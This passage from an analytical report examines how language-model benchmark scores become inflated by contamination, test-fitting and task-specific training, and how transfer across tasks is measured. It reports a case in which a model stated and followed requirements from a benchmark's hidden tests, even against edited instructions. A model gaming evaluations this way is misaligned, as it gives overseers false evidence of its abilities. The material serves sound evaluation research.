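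The limit applies only if developers choose all k models without looking at earlier scores on the test. Scores reveal information about the answers, and someone who uses it can far exceed the limit. Suppose a person fills in 100 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 yes/no questions and learns the score of each sheet. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so each sheet is now slightly better than chance on these questions, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although it would get 50% on new questions. With 1,000 random sheets, it would score about 79%, an excess of about 29 points, while the formula would allow only 5.9 points for 1,000 models.

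Developers adjust their models after seeing test scores, which can lead to overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues looked for this in more than 100 contests on the competition website Kaggle. Entrants could see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, and the organisers used another part only once, for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

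Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why years of reuse did so little harm to their image tests. Researchers mostly pay attention to a new score when it beats the previous best, so they use only a little of the information in the scores. The Ladder, an algorithm for running competitions safely, works on a similar principle. The models people build may also be so alike that luck adds little to the score of whichever one is chosen. Neither reason applies to a test whose questions and answers have entered a language model's training data.

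### Fresh arithmetic problems

Between April and July 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave dozens of models the arithmetic test GSM8K and a newly written counterpart, GSM1k, using the same prompt and scoring program for both. The largest drop on the new problems was about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, as did several little-known models that ranked high on a public leaderboard. The strongest commercial models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both tests.

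Memorisation probably explains part of these drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to drop more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But even the models that dropped the most could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, fell by 6 points and still solved more than half of them.

The strongest models' training data may have included test problems even though their scores held steady. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test problems only from its largest model's data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to do the arithmetic whether or not they have seen the questions. This supports the general-ability account, but only for short problems that can be solved with basic arithmetic. Developers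 could also have trained their models on huge numbers of similar problems, which GSM1k would not reveal.

GSM8K's own test problems have since become unusable for testing some models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) got ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open base model from Baidu, to write out 80.1% of them with the right answers.

### Using a reference model

The drops in accuracy on ImageNet and GSM1k show why a fresh test needs a reference model that certainly never saw the old questions. If the reference model also does worse on the fresh test, the new questions are probably harder.

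Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 old items and 84% on 1,000 fresh ones. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy, so the standard error of the fall is

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

A fall of 6 points is four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a reference model falls from 88% to 83% on the same two tests:

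| | Old test | Fresh test | Fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| Reference model | 88% | 83% | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| Difference | | | 1 point | 2.2 points |

The best estimate is that harder items explain 5 of the 6 points and test-fitting explains 1. Combining the standard errors of the two falls gives a standard error for the 1-point estimate of √(1.5² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.2, and so a 95% interval from about −3 to 5 points. The evaluator therefore has no good evidence of test-fitting, but cannot rule out a moderate amount. With 10,000 items in each test, the margin of error would shrink from about 4.3 points to 1.3. The real margin may already be smaller than calculated, because both models answer the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out.

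A strong model that certainly never saw a famous benchmark is hard to find, so the reference will often be older and weaker. Subtracting one fall from the other can then mislead, because the same increase in difficulty does not cost every model the same number of points. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here s is the model's skill, μ and σ are the average and spread of the items' difficulty, and Φ converts the result into a proportion using the normal distribution. If the reference falls from 70% to 65% and σ stays the same, the formula implies that a model that scored 90% on the old test should score about 87.3% on the fresh one. Harder items would then explain 2.7 of the 6 points, leaving 3.3 unexplained instead of 1. That is still within the margin of error for tests of this size, but with larger tests the two methods would lead to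 quite different conclusions.

Models can also be compared with people. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 403 problems from programming olympiads held between 2023 and 2025, along with the contestants' results. Contestants also do worse when a contest is unusually hard, so a model's rank among them is easier to compare across years than its raw score. GPT-5 solved 63% of the problems and beat an average of about 82% of the contestants, although the researchers counted the best of its eight attempts at each problem. They report almost no relationship between a problem's date and how well models did on it, which is some evidence against memorisation. However, the models could have been trained on many years of earlier olympiad problems.

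### Tests generated from new papers

Writing 1,205 problems by hand takes a lot of work, and the test starts to become less useful once people use it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating a new test every six months from recent research papers. Its system, ArxivRoll, turns a passage from a paper into three kinds of multiple-choice question, in which the model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, choose the sentences that fill a gap, or pick the sentence that comes next. After one round of testing, the researchers publish the questions and stop using them.

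They measure overestimation with a "rugged score". For one public and one private test in the same field, it is

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

The score averages this over the pairs of tests and adds a similar term for tests that have no partner. A model that gets 80% on a public test and 40% on the private one has a score of 0.67. The Phi and Qwen families had the highest rugged scores, some of them above 1.

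These scores are poor evidence of cheating because the two tests measure different skills. A model can be good at answering questions about economics and bad at putting the sentences of an economics paper in order. Some of the private scores also look like formatting failures. In computer science, Qwen3-8B chose the right order 31% of the time, but the larger Qwen3-14B did so only 4.7% of the time and Phi4-Reasoning 2%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The researchers cut off every answer after 50 tokens, so a model that started by reasoning may never have reached its choice. A model that scored 80% on the public test and 5% on the private one for this reason would get a rugged score of 1.76, which Liang and colleagues would interpret as extreme overestimation.

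Their test was not fresh for every model either. The published results come from an edition labelled 2024 but include models released in 2025, which may have trained on the same papers. The commercial models also answered very few questions. GPT-4o's 42.9% in computer science has a margin of about 7.7 points, which implies roughly 40 questions.

Liang and colleagues found that their rankings agreed fairly well with Chatbot Arena's (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76). Their questions therefore measure something related to what that site's visitors like, but the agreement does not show how much any model's public scores overstate its ability.

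The form of a question also affects whether it can reveal memorisation. *Test of Time* (2025) compared models' accuracy on questions about papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Accuracy did not fall after the cutoff on multi-step questions that a language model had written from the papers, but it mostly fell on passages from the same papers with parts removed for the model to fill in. The researchers think rewriting had changed the material so much that the models no longer recognised it. A steady score on rewritten questions is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the source. A steady score may also mean that having read the paper helps little with such questions, which would make them a better test of reasoning.

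### Changing names, numbers and wording

It is easier to keep the task constant by altering old questions than by writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with different names and numbers. The problem about Natalia's 48 clips, for example, could become one about Omar's 62 clips. Many models did worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as one saying that five of the clips were smaller than the rest. They concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

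*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) disputes the result for names and numbers. It retested 20 models, allowing for differences in problem difficulty, and found a statistically significant difference for only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the fall in several cases. A model that makes more mistakes with 487 than with 48 is weak at arithmetic, but it has not necessarily memorised the original problem. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

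Eight significant results are still more than expected by chance, since the usual 5% threshold gives about one false alarm in 20 tests. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that a model is unaffected. The re-evaluation undermines the general claim that language models cannot reason, but particular models may still have real weaknesses.

Another objection to the added sentences is that school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model (or a pupil) might treat the five small clips as relevant and subtract them. An evaluator could check this by giving the same problems to people, or by warning the model that some details are irrelevant.

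More recent experiments with names and wording have found small to moderate effects. For *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark in which models write logical formulas, researchers replaced the symbols in 30 tasks with invented words such as "Blorp". Gemini 3 solved 12 of the original tasks and 10 of the altered ones, while GPT-5.2 solved 20 of the original tasks and 22 of the altered ones. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, but a model that depended on the original symbols should have done much worse on the altered tasks.

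*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a clearer effect when it reworded the premises of logic problems without changing their meaning. For example, "The red box is in front of the blue box" would become "The blue box is behind the red box". The control was to send the original prompt again, because a model may give different answers to identical questions. Two leading GPT models scored between 93% and 96% on this control and between 80% and 84% when every premise was reworded. Changing only the order of the premises made little difference. The models' logic therefore depended partly on phrasing, although most of their performance remained.

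Comparing several models can show whether a rewording has just made the task harder. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) wrote four new versions of each task description in a chip-design benchmark. CodeV, a model specially trained for chip design, did 9.6% worse on the new descriptions, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek did only slightly worse. With these general-purpose models as a rough reference, CodeV's much larger fall suggests that its training tied it to a particular style of description. Reddy and Karmakar recommend combining both methods by using unpublished questions and testing each in several wordings.

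### Changing the rules

Changing a task's rules alters it more than rewording does, because the familiar answer becomes wrong. Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One task was to add numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. The models tested, including GPT-4, did substantially worse under unfamiliar rules than under ordinary ones, though often better than chance.

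These results show that practice under the ordinary rules matters a great deal, as the test-fitting account predicts. But the models may still have some general method, since some of their success under the new rules is hard to explain by recitation. People who have used base 10 all their lives also make more mistakes in base 9. Cunningham's test with a modified version of chess accounts for this by comparing the model's drop in performance with people's. An evaluator should also check that the model understood the new rule, for example by asking it to count from 7 to 12 in base 9.

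MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the idea to current coding agents. It alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers, according to Epoch AI, wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch to limit contamination. The changes affect the requirements or the starting code, and can be as small as a demand for lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models:

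| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

They think the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. The falls are large, but there are only 89 tasks. The standard error of each fall would be 6 or 7 points if repeated attempts at a task nearly always gave the same result and the two versions of a task were no more alike than any other two tasks. The versions have a lot in common, so the true error is probably smaller. A bigger problem is that an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone, and the comparison has no reference model or group of programmers to measure this effect. Both agents also completed more than 60% of the altered tasks, so they can't simply have been repeating stored solutions.

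Qin and colleagues describe a report by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) on Kimi K3.1 and Terminal-Bench. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated requirements that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. The previous version, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these requirements, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original one. This is strong evidence that it had learned something about the test itself, since harder tasks cannot explain why a model would follow a rule it was never given.

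Qin and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own repeat. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. A language model judged the cases, and some are ambiguous. In one task, the model being tested had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have learned them from harmony textbooks, which give similar ranges, but that would not explain why it listed them as instructions.

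Altered tests can also be informal. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a code that describes pictures as lines and shapes. Readers often ask him whether developers train for this. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replies that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican, he would ask for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He adds that the best pelicans at the time still looked terrible, and that an OpenAI employee had denied training for the task.

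His check would expose a developer who had trained only on pelicans and bicycles, but not one who had trained on thousands of drawings of animals on vehicles, because a walrus on a scooter would then be just a new example of a kind of drawing the model had trained on. GSM1k and most altered tests have the same limitation.

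## Giving every model the same preparation

New questions can't show whether a developer trained its model on that kind of question. Suppose two models have equally good knowledge of capital cities, but one was trained on thousands of four-option multiple-choice questions answered by letter, and the other mostly on web pages. The first gives the right letter, while the second may pick "A" whatever the question, as small models often do. New questions about other capitals would produce the same gap, because they have the same format.

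Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, the researchers propose training every language model on the test task before comparing the models.

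Developers train on the test task in several ways. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed examples of instructions and replies into the pretraining text. Google and Meta chose the mixture of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores pretraining documents by similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text.

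Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, cite a result from a 2024 paper by Bi and colleagues on DeepSeek's early models. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on MMLU and similar tests by more than 10 points, but did not change the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. The model had probably become better at choosing between options without learning many more facts. The comparison is not quite conclusive, since MMLU covers academic subjects and new academic facts might not help with trivia.

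### Fine-tuning first and comparing afterwards

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 open base models, trained between 2021 and mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Test every model on MMLU and GSM8K as it is.
2. Estimate the computation used in pretraining as C ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.
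3. Fine-tune every model on the same task data, with three passes through it. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training portions. For GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems.
4. Test every model again and compare models that used similar amounts of computation.

The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of training at about that time. Moving the date by two months in either direction made little difference. They then fitted the equation

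A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

where A is accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 for a test with four options. The constant c_e marks the amount of computation, on a log scale, at which scores start to rise above guessing. Beyond that point, α is the gain for each unit increase in log C. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one. If an older and a newer model used the same computation, every other term cancels out, so θ is the newer model's average lead.

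Before the fine-tuning, newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU (θ = 0.073) and 19 on GSM8K (θ = 0.191). Afterwards, θ was −0.005 for MMLU and within 0.005 of zero for GSM8K, and neither value was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, often starting from scores no better than guessing. The newer models' lead also disappeared among 36 models that developers had already tuned for chat or instructions.

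On five harder benchmarks, the fine-tuning removed only part of the lead in some cases:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 points | Under 0.3 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | Under 0.3 points |
| BBH (mixed reasoning problems) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 (contest mathematics) | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

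The preparation may have been a poor match for the last two. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers deleted six wrong options from each question, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The experiment also can't rule out that the newer models were slightly better at hard questions for some other reason.

### The same questions in another format

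The researchers also changed the format of two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant lead: ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's visual puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators normally score both by giving the model a question without listing the possible answers, then checking which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

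When the researchers presented the same questions with four lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice data removed the lead again, although that data had been chosen for MMLU. Conversely, removing the lettered options from MMLU shrank the newer models' lead on it to less than 1 point.

Leaked questions can't easily explain these results. A model that had memorised the answers would probably do better in both formats, unless it had memorised only the letters, and this would have to be the case for all three benchmarks. The newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions. Their knowledge was not noticeably greater than that of older models trained with the same amount of computation.

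### Two models that change order

A calculation with two hypothetical models shows how equal preparation can reverse a ranking. The older model used 2 × 10²³ operations and the newer one used 10²³, so log C is 23.3 and 23 in base 10. Suppose that α is 0.3 on GSM8K, so that ten times the computation adds 30 points, and that guessing scores zero. Before fine-tuning, c_e is 22.3 and θ is 0.191:

- Older model: 0.3 × (23.3 − 22.3) = 0.30
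- Newer model: 0.3 × (23 − 22.3) + 0.191 = 0.401

Practice lowers c_e to 21.1 and θ to zero:

- Older model: 0.3 × (23.3 − 21.1) = 0.66
- Newer model: 0.3 × (23 − 21.1) = 0.57

The newer model led by 10 points and now trails by 9. The slope is invented, but both values of c_e are close to those that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older models on GSM8K. A school that wanted to use a model immediately should still choose the newer one, but the older one would be better if the school planned to fine-tune it on arithmetic first.

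Real rankings changed too. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranks 61 open models on two question-answering benchmarks. In one of the rankings, Pythia-12B was 23rd and the newer Qwen1.5-14B was 50th, even though Qwen had used about 16 times as much computation. After equal fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B was 14th and Pythia-12B was 33rd. The newer model had been less prepared for the test, so a model's release date is only a rough guide to how well its training matches a particular test.

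### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Older models' scores on MMLU stayed near 25% until pretraining reached about 10²² operations, then climbed quickly. This pattern worried some observers because they couldn't use tests on small models to predict what larger ones would be able to do.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the older models more and more practice, the climb began earlier:

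| Practice questions | Computation at which MMLU scores begin to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The last column shows how well a straight line predicts accuracy from the logarithm of computation, where 1 is a perfect fit. After training on 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at about a twenty-third of the computation needed before, and they rose fairly steadily instead of jumping suddenly. GSM8K showed a similar but weaker pattern. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that fine-tuning makes abilities appear in smaller models.

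For MMLU at least, much of the apparent suddenness of the jump in scores came from the question format. Small models had relevant knowledge that they could not yet express by choosing a letter. An earlier explanation was that the jump came from the scoring, since accuracy gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right answer. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which takes account of the probability the model gives to each option.

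### What the vanishing lead proves

The case that preparation explains the newer models' lead depends on two assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning a finished base model has much the same effect as mixing practice into its pretraining. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the older models and compared them with newer ones. A classifier given only each model's computation and score identified the model's group correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Before the older models were fine-tuned, it was correct 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K.

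The second assumption is that the fine-tuning gives every model about as much practice as it can benefit from, so that earlier practice no longer matters. If the settings suited older models better, the newer models' lead could vanish because of the settings rather than the equal practice. Some of the newer models did get worse at first and needed gentler training, so the researchers let each newer model use whichever of five learning rates gave it the best MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. The newer models' lead was still only half a point.

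What the models learned from the practice is less clear. On MMLU, the change of format suggests that they learned to answer multiple-choice questions. GSM8K had no equivalent check, and 600,000 mathematics problems teach arithmetic as well as the expected form of an answer. The newer models may have been better at school mathematics because their developers had already taught it to them, and the fine-tuning may then have taught it to the older models, which would also remove the lead. Equal preparation shows that a lead came from training on the task, but not whether that training is useful for anything else.

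The experiment also includes only models that are small and old by current standards, and tests them only on short questions. It does not include agents trained with reinforcement learning to write software or use websites, which are the systems Sutskever and Karpathy had in mind when they criticised benchmark-inspired training.

### Equal preparation for reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models more like those systems. Developers had trained these models to reason about mathematics, many of them with reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel first showed that "the same preparation" is hard to define for mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than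 16% depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs almost no training data. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then attempts each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, without access to the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer is most common. If the most common answer to a problem is 72, given in 14 of the 32 attempts, those 14 attempts are rewarded whether or not 72 is correct.

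The first step can be essential. When Wang and Heckel skipped it with one model on a medical diagnosis benchmark, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. The training rewards a model when its answers agree with each other, so always giving the same answer earns the full reward.

In published results, models that various teams had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points in mathematics. After every model received the same two-step preparation, the gap almost vanished. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were really gains in familiarity with the task. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

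The effect is probably smaller than 27 points. The scores before preparation came from different papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones under uniform conditions, so some of the change may be due to differences in testing. They also limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which could lower the scores of models trained to reason at length.

The base model had also been trained on the test questions. However, when Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, accuracy was almost the same on both halves. The method also supplied only one correct answer, so the base model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from it. The result is therefore good evidence that the base model could already solve many problems it had been getting wrong. It is weaker evidence about software agents. Wang and Heckel say that rewarding the most common answer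 does not suit code, and they leave agents to future work.

Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a capable model score poorly. On the medical benchmark, preparation raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. A low score on a specialised test may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the format as much as a lack of knowledge.

### What rankings can still show

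Equal preparation changes individual rankings, but it also makes different benchmarks agree more about which models are best. Zhang and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning each of their 61 models separately for 24 benchmarks. Their measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 for the models as released, which means two benchmarks typically put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 possible pairs of benchmarks.

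After fine-tuning gave every model the same practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, as the general-ability account predicts. This increase is harder to explain if, as Cunningham suggests, scores on different benchmarks rise together mainly because developers cover roughly the same tasks. In that case, giving every model the same practice should not make the benchmarks agree more. But the factor tends to rise with pretraining computation, and models that use more computation have often been trained on more text. A supporter of the lookup-table theory could reply that these models have simply been trained on more tasks of every kind.

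Fine-tuning did not create the shared ranking. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models, before any fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. The ranking on this test agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78). The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers excluded six that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, including some on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion weights.

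Hardt, a co-author of both equal-preparation studies, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In the paper with Zhang, he and his colleagues argue that the two kinds of ranking are useful for different purposes. Testing models as released shows which is ready to use now, but the ranking often changes on another benchmark, even one meant to measure the same skill. A ranking after equal preparation is a better guide to which model will do best after being adapted to a new task.

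Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and supplying training data with every new benchmark. Fine-tuning adds considerable computation. In the earlier study, it took about 10,000 hours of processor time, while testing took about 400. Some companies also make it difficult to fine-tune their commercial models, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a fault of the companies and not of the method. Neither ranking shows how a model will perform on a kind of task it has never been trained on, because fine-tuning trains it on that kind of task before the test.

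## Measuring whether training on one task improves others

The test-fitting argument depends on the premise that training on one task does little for other tasks. Neither fresh questions nor equal preparation can check this premise. The most direct test is to train a model on some kinds of task but not others, and measure how its scores change on both. Sutskever's story of two programming students and Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 are guesses about how such experiments would turn out.

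### The transfer ratio

A simple way to summarise the result is a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = average gain on held-out tasks / average gain on trained tasks

Suppose training raises a model's average score from 50% to 70% on the trained tasks and from 50% to 54% on the held-out ones. The gains are 20 points and 4 points, so the ratio of the held-out gain to the trained gain is 4/20, or 0.2. A ratio of 0 means the held-out score didn't change, a ratio of 1 means it rose as much as the trained score, and a negative ratio means it fell.

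The test-fitting account predicts a ratio near zero for tasks that differ in kind from the trained ones, while the general-ability account predicts a clearly positive ratio that grows as the training becomes more varied. Small experiments can easily fail to distinguish the two. With 500 held-out questions, the 4-point gain has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval is about −2 to 10 points for the gain and −0.1 to 0.5 for the ratio.

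### Fine-tuning on many tasks

The first large experiments of this kind used supervised fine-tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion weights on 62 language datasets, which they had rewritten as plain instructions. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, left one cluster out of the fine-tuning, and tested the resulting model, FLAN, on that cluster. They also removed other datasets closely related to the test. For example, before testing whether FLAN could tell if one sentence follows from another, they removed the datasets about recognising paraphrases.

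FLAN did better than its base model on most of the held-out datasets, and better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 when neither model saw worked examples. The researchers also held out three clusters of tasks and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out clusters rose as they did so and was still rising at the end. Only adding the sentiment-analysis cluster made almost no difference.

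Model size mattered even more. Fine-tuning improved held-out performance in models with 68 and 137 billion weights but reduced it in those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

Much of what FLAN learned was how to follow instructions. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same data without the instructions, performance on held-out tasks was substantially worse. FLAN also beat its base model on only three of seven tasks phrased as unfinished sentences, where an instruction adds little. Following instructions is a very useful general skill, but learning it is different from getting better at inference by practising translation.

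*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar model, T0, with 11 billion weights. Its developers held out four kinds of task from training, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of the size. When they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, median accuracy rose both times on all five inference datasets they tested. But the added datasets included sentence-completion tasks, which the developers had at first held out because they might be too similar to inference. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this similarity rather than from the number of datasets.

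T0's method also worked on a model with only 3 billion weights, which contradicts the FLAN result for small models. T0's developers suggest that their different pretraining method and more varied instructions may explain the difference, but they did not test which was responsible.

### Reinforcement learning under a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training method affects transfer. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either reinforcement learning (RL) or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

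In one task, the model combined four playing cards to make 24. During training a jack, queen or king counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a king, a six, a five and an ace worth 1, a correct answer in training would be (10 − 6) × (5 + 1). Under the test rule the same method gives 42, and a correct answer is (13 + 6 + 5) × 1. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained to give its moves as compass directions and tested on giving them as left and right.

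| Test under the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets described in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets shown in photographs | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The street scores are the share of correct moves. Reinforcement learning helped in all four cases, while further fine-tuning did harm. But the collapse to 1.3% probably overstates how much ability the model lost. A model that has learned to answer "north" when the route leads north gets no credit if the only acceptable answers are "left" and "right", even if it can still identify the correct direction.

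The title claims more than the experiment supports. The tests change a rule within a familiar task, so they show transfer only to a close variant of that task, and the improvement on the card game was only 3 or 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning also needed the initial fine-tuning, because without it the base model produced rambling text instead of an answer the program could check, and every run on the card game failed. The choice of training examples may matter as well as the method, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a follow-up on similar models, tries to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

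### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is a natural place to look for transfer to less similar tasks, because so much reinforcement learning uses it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models that various teams had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects, though they carried over more often in models trained with reinforcement learning than in fine-tuned ones.

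Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran their own experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using three methods. One version learned by reinforcement learning, and the other two imitated a larger model's solutions, with or without its long reasoning. The held-out tests covered other kinds of reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their scores give these transfer ratios:

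| Training method | Gain in mathematics | Ratio for other reasoning | The same without ACPBench | Ratio for tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 26.2 points | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Imitating long reasoning | 22.1 points | 0.69 | 0.04 | −1.11 |
| Imitating short solutions | 4.6 points | 3.05 | −0.20 | −3.63 |

ACPBench, a set of planning questions, strongly affects these figures. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and the three trained versions all scored between 65% and 70%, including the one that had hardly improved in mathematics. Models that learned such different amounts of mathematics are unlikely to have gained almost the same planning ability from it. It is more likely that the base model scored low because it gave its answers in a form the scoring program did not accept. Without ACPBench, the ratio for reinforcement learning falls from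 0.80 to 0.36. That is still a lot of transfer, including a rise from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems.

Answers in the wrong format can also make fine-tuning look more harmful than it is. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains invented information, the two fine-tuned versions scored 2.3% and 3.3%, far less than a model would get by guessing yes or no.

Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index divides relative gains rather than percentage-point gains. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, and a rise from 50% to 60% as 20%. For other kinds of reasoning, the index is 79.6 for the version trained with reinforcement learning and 741.5 for the version that improved least in mathematics. Any such ratio becomes unstable when the gain on the trained tasks is small, so readers also need to see both gains.

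### The same training in two models

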